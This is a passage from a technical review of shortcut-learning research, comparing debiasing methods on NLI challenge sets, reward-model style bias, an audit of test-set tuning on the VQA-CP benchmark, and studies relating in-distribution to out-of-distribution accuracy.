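| MNLI, with hypothesis-only debiasing | 84.3 ± 0.3 | 80.5 ± 0.4 | 83.5 ± 0.4 | 84.6 ± 0.2 |
| MNLI-hard, matched | 76.8 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 78.3 |
| FEVER | 85.8 ± 0.1 | 83.1 ± 0.7 | 83.3 ± 0.3 | 86.4 ± 0.2 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | 57.9 ± 1.1 | 60.4 ± 2.4 | 61.7 ± 1.5 | 60.5 ± 0.4 |
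| FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 | 64.4 ± 0.6 | 64.9 ± 1.6 | 65.5 ± 0.7 | 66.2 ± 0.6 |

For word overlap, confidence regularization kept MNLI accuracy at 84.3 ± 0.1, the same mean as standard training. Product of experts lost 1.6 points on the matched test set, and learned-mixin lost a little. The 1.6-point figure comes from one run per method, the one with the median OOD score, because the MNLI organizers limit test submissions.

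Confidence regularization matched product of experts on HANS without the ID loss, so that loss was at least partly avoidable. But on MNLI-hard, confidence regularization gained 1.5 points, while product of experts gained 3.0. On FEVER, product of experts lost 2.5 points of ID accuracy and learned-mixin lost 2.7, yet learned-mixin gained only half a point on the second symmetric set. A simpler method, which gives less weight to examples whose claims contain word sequences that correlate with the label, did well, scoring 85.5% on FEVER and 61.7% and 66.5% on the symmetric sets.

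The third task was to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. In the training data, pairs that share many words are usually duplicates. The challenge set, PAWS, consists of pairs with nearly the same words, but most of the pairs differ in meaning.

| Accuracy (%) | Quora duplicates | Quora non-duplicates | PAWS duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
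| Learned-mixin | 77.5 | 91.9 | 69.7 | 51.7 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Confidence regularization | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |

Learned-mixin raised accuracy on PAWS non-duplicates by 41.9 points and lowered it on duplicates by 27.2, so much of the change comes from answering "not a duplicate" more often. If a model gave that answer to a random share of the pairs, its two accuracies would add up to 100, whatever the share. The two accuracies add up to 106.7 for standard training, 121.4 for learned-mixin and 110.8 for confidence regularization. By this measure, all three debiased models became better at telling the pairs apart, but the improvement is much smaller than their gains in non-duplicate accuracy.

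Utama and colleagues attribute their method's poor result to the training data. Word overlap alone correctly classifies almost 80% of the Quora training pairs, and the bias-only model gives the right answer with more than 80% confidence on 53% of them, compared with 12% of MNLI training pairs. Most of the student's targets are therefore close to uniform, so it learns little from them. When the researchers added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training data, confidence regularization reached 77.05% on the rest of PAWS, against 71.63% for standard training on the same data.

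### Where the gains and losses come from

Utama and colleagues ran two ablations to see which parts of confidence regularization matter. In the first, they trained a student on the teacher's unscaled probabilities, which is plain self-distillation and uses no information about any shortcut. This student scored 84.6% on MNLI and 64.4% on HANS, so 3.3 of the 8.0 points that confidence regularization gained on HANS came without any debiasing. Self-distillation also came within half a point of learned-mixin on HANS. Learned-mixin's gain was 3.8 points, which is small enough relative to its spread to need a significance test. In the second ablation, they used the scaled probabilities only to weight the training examples, and the model scored 65.3% on HANS.

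They also examined why product of experts lost accuracy on MNLI. Most of the loss came from examples that the bias-only model could solve. When they added the bias-only model back at test time, ID accuracy returned to the level of standard training and HANS accuracy fell back to its original poor level. This confirms that the main model had left part of the task to the bias-only model. It does not show how much of the loss was necessary, because adding the bias-only model back would restore accuracy on those examples whether or not the main model could have learned to solve them from the real evidence.

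The earlier experiments by He and colleagues show that much depends on the two models involved. They trained BERT on MNLI against three bias-only models. One read only the hypothesis, one received the words of both sentences without their order, and one used hand-built features, mainly word overlap. They also tried deleting every training example that the bias-only model got right. For HANS they report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, instead of accuracy. On the non-entailment class, a model that always answers "entailment" has an F1 of 0, and one that never answers "entailment" has an F1 of 66.7.

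| BERT's training | MNLI accuracy | HANS non-entailment F1: lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5 | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| Against hypothesis-only model | 84.3 | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| Against unordered words | 82.1 | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| Against hand-built features | 81.7 | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |
| Deleting examples the hand-built features solve | 51.7 | 66.0 | 66.3 | 67.3 |

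The hand-built features gave the best results on two of the three heuristics, as expected of a bias-only model designed for the shortcut, but they lowered the MNLI score by 2.8 points. Deleting examples produced a model that had learned the reverse shortcut. It almost always answered "not entailment", so its F1 on the entailment class was at most 10, despite good scores in the last three columns. It would have scored well on a test set with only non-entailment pairs.

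The second row is harder to explain, because a hypothesis-only model cannot see word overlap, yet training against it produced the highest score on lexical overlap with almost no drop in MNLI accuracy. He et al. trained BERT for eight passes through the data when debiasing and four in standard training, so some of the improvement may come from longer training. They also don't report deviations between runs, and the lexical overlap score is one of the least stable measures in this literature.

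Weaker main models lost far more accuracy. With the hand-built features, a model that only compares individual words fell from 72.2% to 58.8% on MNLI, and one that also reads the sentences in order fell from 78.1% to 68.9%. The best possible classifier without the shortcut is the same for all three models, so the larger drops reflect how little the weaker models could learn beyond the shortcut.

He et al. also inserted a shortcut into SNLI, an older inference dataset drawn from image captions, by putting the name of a label at the start of each hypothesis. In training, the label was correct in a chosen share of examples and random in the rest. In testing, it was always random. With a share of 90%, the model with standard training lost about 20 points of accuracy compared with no inserted shortcut, while the debiased models lost at most about 5. When the label was correct in every training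 example, the debiased models did no better than chance, because the bias-only model was always right and they had no gradient to learn from.

### The same methods in later studies

Later papers repeat these comparisons with other bias-only models and training settings, and the results differ. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses TinyBERT as the bias-only model, a small language model that picks up whatever shortcuts are easy to learn. Ravuru and Srivastava instead gave their bias-only model a list of surface features that a language model had proposed and statistical tests had confirmed. For product of experts on BERT, the three studies compare as follows.

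| Study | Change on MNLI | HANS, standard training | HANS, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utama and colleagues | −1.6 | 61.1 ± 1.1 | 69.2 ± 2.6 |
| Lyu and colleagues | −2.5 | 61.2 ± 1.2 | 67.3 ± 1.2 |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | −0.9 | 52.4 ± 1.7 | 63.8 ± 4.1 |

The direction is the same each time, which is good evidence that the trade-off is real for this method, but the sizes are much less stable. Standard BERT scores about nine points lower on HANS in the third study than in the other two, a gap as large as a typical debiasing gain. The training settings differ (Ravuru and Srivastava used an effective batch size of 1,024, for instance), but no experiment isolates the cause. Comparing HANS scores from different papers is therefore not very informative.

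Confidence regularization replicated less well. With TinyBERT as the bias-only model, Lyu and colleagues found an accuracy of 64.9 ± 1.1 on HANS, with no loss on MNLI. The gain on HANS was 3.7 points, compared with 8.0 in the original paper by Utama and colleagues. This is close to the gain from plain self-distillation in the original paper. On FEVER, the method lost 1.8 points of ID accuracy, where Utama and colleagues had found a gain of 0.6. Its ability to match product of experts therefore seems to depend on a bias-only model that targets the right shortcut.

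*DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents divergence-based regularization, which tries to reduce reliance on shortcuts without naming them. The method finds the three words that most influence a standard model's prediction on each example, and hides them more often when those words alone make a small model very confident. It penalizes the main model if hiding the words changes its output. BERT stayed at 84.5% on MNLI and rose from 62.4% to 68.6% on HANS. On the Quora task it fell from 91.0% to 90.7%, and on PAWS it rose from 33.5% to 41.8%.

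The paper says that its method beats all the others on HANS, but its results table lists an earlier method at 68.7%. Several of the competing scores, including those for product of experts and confidence regularization, come from an earlier paper and have no standard deviations. The evidence that the method improves on standard BERT is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves on competing methods. On the two versions of FEVER-Symmetric, it scores 4.1 and 2.0 points below the method of Lyu and colleagues.

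### Shortcuts that remain inside the model

A model can do better on HANS and still represent word overlap internally. Researchers check this with a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether an example contains the shortcut feature from the model's internal representation of it. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that the more strongly a model was pushed toward unbiased predictions during training, the more its representations encoded the bias.

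Lyu and colleagues repeated the test and compared the results with accuracy. During training, their own method, debiasing contrastive learning (DCT), pulls together the representations of examples with the same label but dissimilar shortcut features, and pushes apart those of examples with different labels but similar shortcut features.

| BERT trained on MNLI | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy | Probe accuracy for word overlap |
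|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.2 | 61.2 | 88.8 |
| Example reweighting | 82.6 | 66.2 | 90.4 |
| Product of experts | 81.6 | 67.3 | 92.4 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.2 | 64.9 | 93.3 |
| DCT | 84.2 | 68.3 | 85.4 |

All three older methods made the shortcut easier to extract from the model. The same held for subsequences and negation words on MNLI, and for negation words on FEVER. On SNLI, the probe's accuracy for word overlap fell slightly after reweighting and product of experts, but a second measure, based on how compactly the representation encodes the feature, rose.

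Lyu and colleagues conclude that the older methods change how the model uses the shortcut but do not remove it. However, the probe cannot show whether the model still relies on the information it encodes. Even a model that reasons well about two sentences has to encode which words they share. Product of experts may also encourage the model to encode the shortcut, because a model that can detect where the bias-only model goes wrong can correct for it. A high probe score mainly indicates that further training on biased data could bring the old behavior back, since the feature is still available.

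Erasing the feature outright can be much worse. Ravuru and Srivastava tested LEACE, which removes the directions in BERT's representations that correspond to the shortcut features. It lowered MNLI accuracy by about 15 points and raised average HANS accuracy only to 57.3%, partly because accuracy on the entailment half of HANS fell to 72%.

DCT appears to avoid both problems, but its advantage on HANS depends on its settings, including the threshold for choosing examples that contradict the shortcut. Lyu and colleagues tried five thresholds, and the one they used, 0.6, gave the highest HANS accuracy. MNLI accuracy was highest at 0.8, though by less than a tenth of a point. At that threshold, HANS accuracy was 64.9%, the same as with confidence regularization. A researcher who chose the threshold on the ID development set would have reported no advantage over that method on HANS.

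### Fine-tuned language models and reward models

Work on large language models from 2025 and 2026 often reports only one of in-distribution and shifted accuracy, or does not clearly separate them. *C2PO* (2025) reports 99.6% on HANS but lists HANS among its in-domain test sets, so the score does not show how the model handles an unseen shift. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) reports gains on both MNLI, from 58.9% to 65.3%, and HANS, from 54.3% to 71.9%. However, that experiment removed the MNLI training pairs in which high overlap goes with entailment or negation with contradiction. In the remaining training data, high overlap is a sign against entailment, so ordinary MNLI test pairs are no longer in-distribution either.

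The clearest newer evidence of a trade-off comes from reward models, which are language models fine-tuned on people's choices between two responses. Developers use their scores to train other models. Reward models tend to give higher scores to long or heavily formatted responses. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested corrections for this bias on RM-Bench, a set of response pairs. In the easy part of RM-Bench, the better response has the more polished style, and in the hard part, the worse response does. The results below are for a reward model with 7 billion parameters.

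| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.43 | 75.74 | 49.82 | 71.33 |
| Fixed penalty for length | 82.39 | 77.11 | 59.55 | 73.02 |
| Subtracting the estimated effect of length | 59.64 | 74.13 | 80.07 | 71.28 |
| Suppressing style-related neurons | 88.95 | 75.74 | 49.04 | 71.24 |

Subtracting the estimated effect of length lowered accuracy on the easy part by 29 points and raised it on the hard part by 30, while the overall score hardly changed. The corrected model now does better when style points to the wrong answer, so the correction went too far. The fourth row is the method that Shinoda and colleagues propose, which they present as free of the trade-off. On this model it showed little trade-off because it changed every score by less than a point. On a smaller model it gained 1.9 points on the hard part and lost 0.5 on the easy part.

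The trade-off can carry over to models trained with these scores. When Shinoda and colleagues added the length penalty to the smaller reward model and used it to train a Llama model, the Llama model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 37.5% to 44.5%, but its unadjusted win rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%.

In a flattery experiment in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) inserted "Yes, you are right." into some responses in the training data, more often into the preferred one. When 80% of the pairs contained the phrase, and it was in the preferred response in 70% of those, their method raised accuracy from 86.4% to 87.2% on natural test pairs and from 79.7% to 86.2% on pairs with the phrase added to the worse response. These results do not rule out a trade-off, because the natural test pairs do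 not contain the inserted phrase and a model that relies on it gains nothing there. A true ID test would have included the phrase in the same proportions as the training data, and a model that ignored it might have lost accuracy on that test.

### One challenge set per shortcut

Utama and colleagues tested each debiased model only on the challenge set for its own shortcut, which was HANS for word overlap and MNLI-hard for hypothesis words. Their comparison therefore supports claims about which method handles a particular shortcut better under one training recipe. It cannot show whether a model that relied less on overlap came to rely more on negation words, because HANS targets only overlap.

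Two tests of the same shortcut can give conflicting results. He and colleagues used a second test for word overlap, which adds an irrelevant phrase such as "true is true" to a sentence pair. This lowers the overlap, so a model that relies on overlap should miss more entailments. Training against the hand-built features had given BERT its best results on two of the three HANS heuristics, but it lowered the entailment F1 on this test from 19.2 to 15.0. He and colleagues suggest that the added phrases also disturb models in ways unrelated to overlap. If so, the test measures more than reliance on overlap, and the same could be true of HANS, which uses short template sentences.

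Average accuracy on HANS can also hide uneven gains across its categories. In Ravuru and Srivastava's runs, product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailment pairs from 9.5% to 54.3% for lexical overlap, but only from 1.4% to 15.3% for subsequences and from 5.3% to 29.0% for constituents. With product of experts, lexical overlap accuracy ranged from 37.4% to 74.7% across the three seeds. On SNLI, a dataset for the same task that was not built to break the shortcut, accuracy was 80.1% with standard training and 80.2% with product of experts.

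The ranking of methods can also change with the task. Ravuru and Srivastava also tested deep feature reweighting, which retrains only a model's last layer on data balanced between groups. On MNLI it lowered BERT's accuracy by 3.4 points without a compensating gain on HANS. In CivilComments, a model must classify online comments as toxic or harmless, and the shortcut is the mention of a social group. Deep feature reweighting raised worst-group accuracy on this task from 59.0% to 71.8%, while product of experts reached 66.0%. A frozen network may already separate toxic from harmless comments well enough for a new last layer to fix the error, whereas the overlap shortcut in MNLI seems to be spread through more of the network.

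## An audit of visual question answering: tuning on the shifted test set

Like Utama and colleagues, researchers in visual question answering (VQA) had no development set from the shifted distribution, but most tuned their methods on the shifted test set itself. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) audited this practice and two others on VQA-CP, the field's standard out-of-distribution benchmark. They found that methods with no practical use could beat published ones.

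### How VQA-CP divides the questions

A VQA model usually picks its answer from a fixed list of a thousand or more, and it can often guess the answer from the question alone. Niu and Zhang (2021) note in *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering* that about 40% of sports questions in the first version of the main VQA dataset have the answer "tennis". The second version, VQA v2, pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers, which weakens such patterns but does not remove them. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) report in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* that a model that never sees the image still scores 43.0% on VQA v2. They built VQA-CP ("changing priors") to penalize this kind of guessing.

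They pooled the training and validation questions of VQA v2 and grouped together questions that begin with the same few words and have the same answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if both answers are "white", but not if one is "white" and the other is "black". They then put each whole group in either the training set or the test set. They also made sure that nearly all the words in the test questions appeared in the training set, so that models would not fail merely because a word was new. The current version has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions.

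Because groups stay whole, an answer that is common for a question type in training is rare for that type in the test set. If the "no" group for questions beginning "Is there a" goes to training and the "yes" group goes to the test set, "no" becomes the usual answer in training and "yes" in testing. The separation is imperfect, partly because the people who answered the questions sometimes disagreed. The same happens for question types with more possible answers, such as "What sport", where the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "baseball" in the test set. The two distributions are roughly inverted, although the split was only meant to make them different.

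Existing models did much worse under this split. The accuracy of a widely used attention model fell from 52.0% on VQA v2 to 25.0%, and that of always giving the most common training answer for the question type fell from 32.1% to 8.8%. Agrawal and colleagues also proposed a new model, which beat the attention model by an average of 7.1 points (standard error 1.4) across four versions of the split made with different random seeds. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from a lucky split, but all four versions follow the same grouping rule, so a method that benefits from the reversal would benefit in every one.

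### Three practices

Many methods for VQA-CP depend on knowledge of how the data was split. Some take the question's opening words as a separate input, or even use the question-type labels that defined the split. Others train the model, by design or by accident, to avoid whichever answer was common in training. Neither approach would help much against a shortcut in the image, such as a racket that suggests "tennis".

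The second practice is choosing checkpoints and hyperparameters on the test set. Most researchers did this because VQA-CP has no validation set and questions held out from its training data do not reflect the shift. Such tuning makes the reliance on the known split harder to see. A researcher may not intend to reverse the training answers, but a test set that rewards reversal will favor the settings that reverse them most.

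To show that their methods preserved ID accuracy, researchers also trained a second copy of the model on VQA v2 and reported its accuracy there. They used a second copy because the VQA-CP training set contains questions from the VQA v2 validation set. But that copy learned from data with a different distribution of answers, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the model that produced the OOD score.

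Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, checked 16 methods for the same practices. They counted 14 that rely on how the split was constructed, 14 that select on the test set and 15 that retrain to measure in-distribution accuracy.

### Guessing that beats trained models

Teney, Kafle and colleagues built baselines that openly exploit the benchmark. The simplest counts how often each answer occurs with each question type in training, then guesses at random in the same proportions. An inverted version guesses each answer with probability inversely proportional to its count. With two possible answers, this swaps their shares, so if 80% of the training answers are "no", it guesses "yes" 80% of the time. Neither version uses the image or anything in the question beyond its type.

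Another baseline uses UpDn, a standard VQA network, but excludes the answer it ranks as most likely. The table shows accuracy on the VQA-CP test set. "Other" covers answers other than yes, no or a number, such as colors and objects.

| OOD accuracy (%) | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 10.4 | 25.9 | 9.3 | 2.6 |
| Random guessing, inverted | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
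| UpDn | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 |
| UpDn, top answer forbidden | 40.6 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 |
| Learned-mixin with its penalty, as published | 52.0 | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 |

Inverted guessing scored higher on yes/no and number questions than any published method in the comparison. It fails on the other questions because they have too many possible answers to guess the right one by chance. Forbidding the top answer nearly doubled UpDn's accuracy on yes/no questions but cut its overall accuracy on data like the training set from 64.7% to 30.9%.

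HANS is balanced, so a model that always reversed the word-overlap rule would do no better there than one that always followed it. VQA-CP has no such balance, so a model can score well on it by reversing a bias from training, even if it doesn't understand the questions.

### One regularizer, three measurements

The most realistic baseline resembles published debiasing methods. During training, the researchers pair a copy of each question with an image taken at random from another question. They then add a penalty equal to the probability that the model gives to the correct answer on this mismatched pair, multiplied by a weight. The penalty is meant to stop the model from answering confidently when the image doesn't support the answer.

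They measured accuracy on the VQA-CP test set, on 8,000 questions held out from the VQA-CP training set, and on VQA v2 after retraining. Only the held-out questions measure the ID accuracy of the model tested on the VQA-CP test set.

| Penalty weight | OOD: VQA-CP test | ID: held-out VQA-CP questions | ID as usually reported: retrained on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (UpDn) | 38.8 | 64.7 | 59.9 |
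| 5 | 51.2 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| 12 | 55.4 | 54.2 | 57.2 |

At a weight of 12, the model that gained 16.6 points lost 10.5 points of ID accuracy, but the usual report would give the loss as 2.7. At a weight of 5, the loss is about 5.5 points on held-out questions but only 0.7 after retraining.

The penalty explains most of this difference. A random image carries no information about the right answer, so the model can use only the question on the mismatched pairs. Suppose that 80% of the training answers to some type of yes/no question are "no". The average penalty is then 0.8 times the probability of "no" plus 0.2 times the probability of "yes", which is smallest when the model always answers "yes". The regularizer therefore rewards the model for guessing the rarer answer.

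If "yes" and "no" are equally common, the average penalty is 0.5 whatever the model answers, so the penalty does not push the model to reverse its answers. VQA v2 is close to this case because it pairs each question with images that have different answers, so retraining on it removes the imbalance that made the method harmful. On yes/no questions, a weight of 12 lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 64.2% on the held-out VQA-CP questions, but only from 77.7% to 76.5% on VQA v2.

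Even after retraining, forbidding the top answer lowered accuracy on VQA v2 by 28 points, because that rule does damage whatever the training data look like. A large loss after retraining is therefore informative, although a small one may only mean that the method had little bias to act on.

The two ID measurements also used different checkpoints. In their own experiments, Teney, Kafle and colleagues followed the common practice of choosing the epoch (pass through the training data) with the highest accuracy on the VQA-CP test set. For the retrained copy, they chose the epoch with the highest accuracy on VQA v2 validation data. Some of the 10.5-point loss may therefore come from stopping at an epoch that suited the shifted data. But they chose the epoch for unregularized UpDn the same way, so this alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

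Almost none of the OOD gain came from the "other" questions, where accuracy rose from 44.0% to 44.2% at a weight of 12. At a weight of 5, it rose to 46.0%, but ID accuracy on these questions fell by 2.3 points. Choosing the weight with the best overall score therefore lost part of the small gain on the questions that are hardest to answer by guessing.

### The recommendations and the reach of the evidence

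The audit mainly recommends scoring the same trained model, with the same hyperparameters, on both distributions. It suggests holding out 8,000 random questions from the VQA-CP training set for the in-distribution score. It also advises researchers to focus on the "other" questions, tune baselines as carefully as new methods, check that a regularizer's effect grows with its weight, and report small improvements as averages over several seeds. For new benchmarks, it suggests several kinds and degrees of shift instead of one.

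This advice doesn't cover how to choose a checkpoint on VQA-CP without the test set. Held-out training questions are the obvious substitute. Researchers who developed earlier methods had found them adequate for tuning and early stopping, even though accuracy on them cannot predict out-of-distribution accuracy.

The baselines show that a model can score well on VQA-CP without looking at the image, but finding out whether a particular published method does so requires analyzing that method. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) analyzed methods that train a model to attend to the image regions people consider relevant. Training with random regions improved accuracy on VQA-CP about as much as training with the human ones, even when the random regions changed in every epoch.

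Some gains seem to remain under the audit's stricter test. When training and testing used only "other" questions, a method called unshuffling raised OOD accuracy from 43.3% to 48.1% and lowered ID accuracy by 0.8 points. Gradient supervision raised both OOD and ID accuracy by about 1.4 points. Members of the audit team developed both methods. The audit also doesn't report how much results vary between seeds, so a difference of one or two points is weak evidence.

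An audit of one benchmark also cannot establish how common the problem is elsewhere. It can identify conditions that make the problem likely, which here were a publicly known shift, a test set where the shortcut mostly fails, and no separate data for selection. Other benchmarks have to be checked individually to see whether they reward reversal.

### New benchmarks with the old training data

Three later benchmarks keep the original training data and select difficult cases from the evaluation data, so that one model receives both an ordinary and a shifted score. *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) introduced GQA-OOD, which separates rare from frequent answers within narrow groups of questions. A blue rose, for example, counts as rare. Unlike VQA-CP, GQA-OOD has a shifted validation set separate from the test set.

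*Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) introduces VQA-CE, which is built from about 1.1 million simple rules mined from the VQA v2 training set. One rule predicts "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. The shifted score is accuracy on the 63,298 validation questions where every applicable rule gives a wrong answer. About 90% of the rules combine words with objects in the image, so the test covers many shortcuts that VQA-CP does not.

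Si and colleagues built VQA-VS by randomly splitting the pooled VQA v2 data and drawing nine shifted sets from the ID test set, one for each type of shortcut. They select checkpoints on ID validation data because, they argue, nobody would have data from the shifted distribution in a real application. The table compares UpDn with and without learned-mixin on all four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Shifted accuracy: UpDn | Shifted accuracy: learned-mixin | Ordinary accuracy: UpDn | Ordinary accuracy: learned-mixin |
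|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP, with retraining on VQA v2 | 41.6 | 52.0 | 65.3 | 56.4 |
| GQA-OOD, rare and frequent answers | 42.1 | 32.2 | 49.1 | 35.9 |
| VQA-CE, counterexamples and easy questions | 33.9 | 34.3 | 76.7 | 73.1 |
| VQA-VS, mean of nine shifted sets and ID test | 46.8 | 45.9 | 65.2 | 56.9 |

The 10-point gain on VQA-CP does not appear on any of the other test sets. On GQA-OOD, learned-mixin lost about 10 points on rare answers, where it might have been expected to help, even though Kervadec and colleagues removed its penalty because it worked better without one. Dancette and colleagues, including Teney, found that the random-image regularizer gained 15.6 points on VQA-CP but only 0.5 on the VQA-CE counterexamples.

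The gains do not carry over to the new tests, but these tests differ from VQA-CP in more than the reversal. VQA v2 has weaker question-based patterns than the VQA-CP training set, which leaves less for these methods to correct, and VQA-CE mainly tests other shortcuts. On the closest match, the VQA-VS set that uses question types alone, learned-mixin scored 33.4% and UpDn 32.4%.

Si and colleagues also varied the strength of a method that gives less weight to examples with common answers. Stronger reweighting raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 52.1% to 55.7%, but on VQA-VS it lowered the shifted average from 45.0% to 43.3% and ID accuracy from 62.7% to 54.7%. A researcher who tuned this setting on VQA-CP would have chosen the version that did worse on both parts of the newer benchmark. LXMERT, a model pretrained on a large set of images and text, scored lower than learned-mixin on VQA-CP but higher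 on all nine shifted sets in VQA-VS.

### Use of VQA-CP since the audit

Papers on new debiasing methods adopted the recommendations only in part. Niu and Zhang added the held-out check but still used retraining on VQA v2 for their main ID results. Their figures confirm that this choice affects the measured loss. A method that adds artificial training examples to learned-mixin scored 57.0% on VQA v2 after retraining, compared with 63.4% for UpDn, a loss of about 6 points. On held-out VQA-CP questions, the same method scored 53.9%, compared with 64.7% for UpDn in the audit. That is a loss of about 11 points, although the two scores come from different papers.

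*Towards Robust Visual Question Answering* (2022) cites the audit on the lack of a validation set but picks its checkpoints on the test set, as its baselines did. Its method trains on questions with the opening words shuffled or removed. With UpDn, it raised VQA-CP accuracy from 39.7% to 48.2% when the test questions were also shuffled, and to 42.8% when their words were in normal order. The shuffled form worked best on the VQA-CP test set and the normal form on VQA v2, so a user would need to know which distribution a question came from to choose between them.

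The survey *Robust Visual Question Answering* (2023) still described VQA-CP as the most commonly used OOD dataset, and listed tuning on the test split among its shortcomings. Some method papers tested more broadly, such as *Generative Bias for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2022), which used GQA-OOD and VQA-CE alongside VQA-CP. Others kept the older pairing, such as *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025), which reports 71.33% on VQA-CP and takes its ID accuracy from VQA v2. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) does the same with both versions of the datasets, and calls VQA-CP a rigorous testing ground because of its skewed answers.

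The same reversal appears in newer datasets. *Cause-Effect Driven Optimization for Robust Medical Visual Question Answering with Language Biases* (2025) re-splits two sets of questions about medical images. For each question type, it divides the questions with the most common answer between training and test in a ratio of 39 to 1, and those with the second most common answer in a ratio of 1 to 39. If a type had 80 "no" answers and 40 "yes" answers, training would get 78 "no" and 1 "yes", and the test set would get 2 "no" and 39 "yes". Inverted guessing would do very well on such questions.

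Newer work on vision-language models, which generate text about images, mostly treats VQA-CP as background. A model trained on VQA v2 or similar data may already have seen the answers that VQA-CP withholds. Dancette and colleagues had left a pretrained model out of their VQA-CP comparison for a related reason, that its pretraining data were balanced. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) favors tests that pair a question with an image contradicting the expected answer, which VQA-CP does not do for individual questions. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) uses four differently worded questions about each image to separate the effects of wording and image.

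*Seeing is Believing* (2026) estimates each model's expectations by first asking the question without the image. It then adds the image and, among questions answered wrongly the first time, counts how often the model repeats the same answer. This needs no special training set, so there is no known split to exploit. But a model that always changed its answer when shown the image would score perfectly without using the image correctly, so the rate is meaningful only alongside accuracy.

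## How the two accuracies relate across many models

The comparisons so far involve a few methods at a time. Other researchers train hundreds or thousands of models on one dataset and plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. The model with the best ID accuracy is also a good choice for shifted data if the points rise from left to right, and a bad choice if they fall.

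### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers and random forests to large image networks. On most of the shifts they studied, the two accuracies lay close to a straight line when plotted against each other on probit scales.

The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84.1% has a probit of 1, and 97.7% has a probit of 2, so going from 50% to 84.1% is the same size step on the probit scale as going from 84.1% to 97.7%. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a trend on the ordinary scale has to bend near the top. The probit scale stretches that region, so the trend can stay straight.

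The table gives the fit for some of the shifts. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a replication | 219 | 0.996 |
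| FMoW, satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, photographs from wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam | Cameras in other places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2, changing the hyperparameters, the amount of training data or the number of epochs moved models along the line relating ID accuracy to shifted accuracy, and rarely off it. For a shift like this one, picking the epoch with the best ID accuracy loses almost no accuracy on the shifted data.

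Miller and colleagues use a simple model to show why a line might appear. The data has two classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and pushes the clouds in a random direction. In high dimensions, if OOD accuracy is plotted against ID accuracy on the probit scale, almost any linear classifier falls near a line through the origin with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier with 84.1% ID accuracy would have about 75.8% OOD accuracy, and one with 97.7% would have about 91.9%.

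The proof assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of the classifier. Miller and colleagues note that the relationship can be far from linear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. Challenge sets are closer to this adversarial case, since HANS targets rules its designers expected models to follow.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. When they added ordinary random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, R² fell to 0.44, but it was 0.93 for noise with the same statistical structure as the images. On Camelyon17, where a model must find tumors in tissue images from a hospital that was not in its training data, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this spread. Miller and colleagues leave open whether raising ID accuracy is the best way to raise OOD accuracy.

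### Five patterns

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, studied many more shifts, testing over 31,000 fine-tuned image networks of nine pretrained designs on 172 ID-OOD dataset pairs. The two accuracies rose together along a clear line on only some of the pairs. They describe three other patterns, and Teney and colleagues add a fifth that Wenzel and colleagues never saw, a falling line.

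| Pattern | Usual explanation | Example | Choosing by ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line | The shift is mild, and the same features work on both sides | Clip art to sketches | Works |
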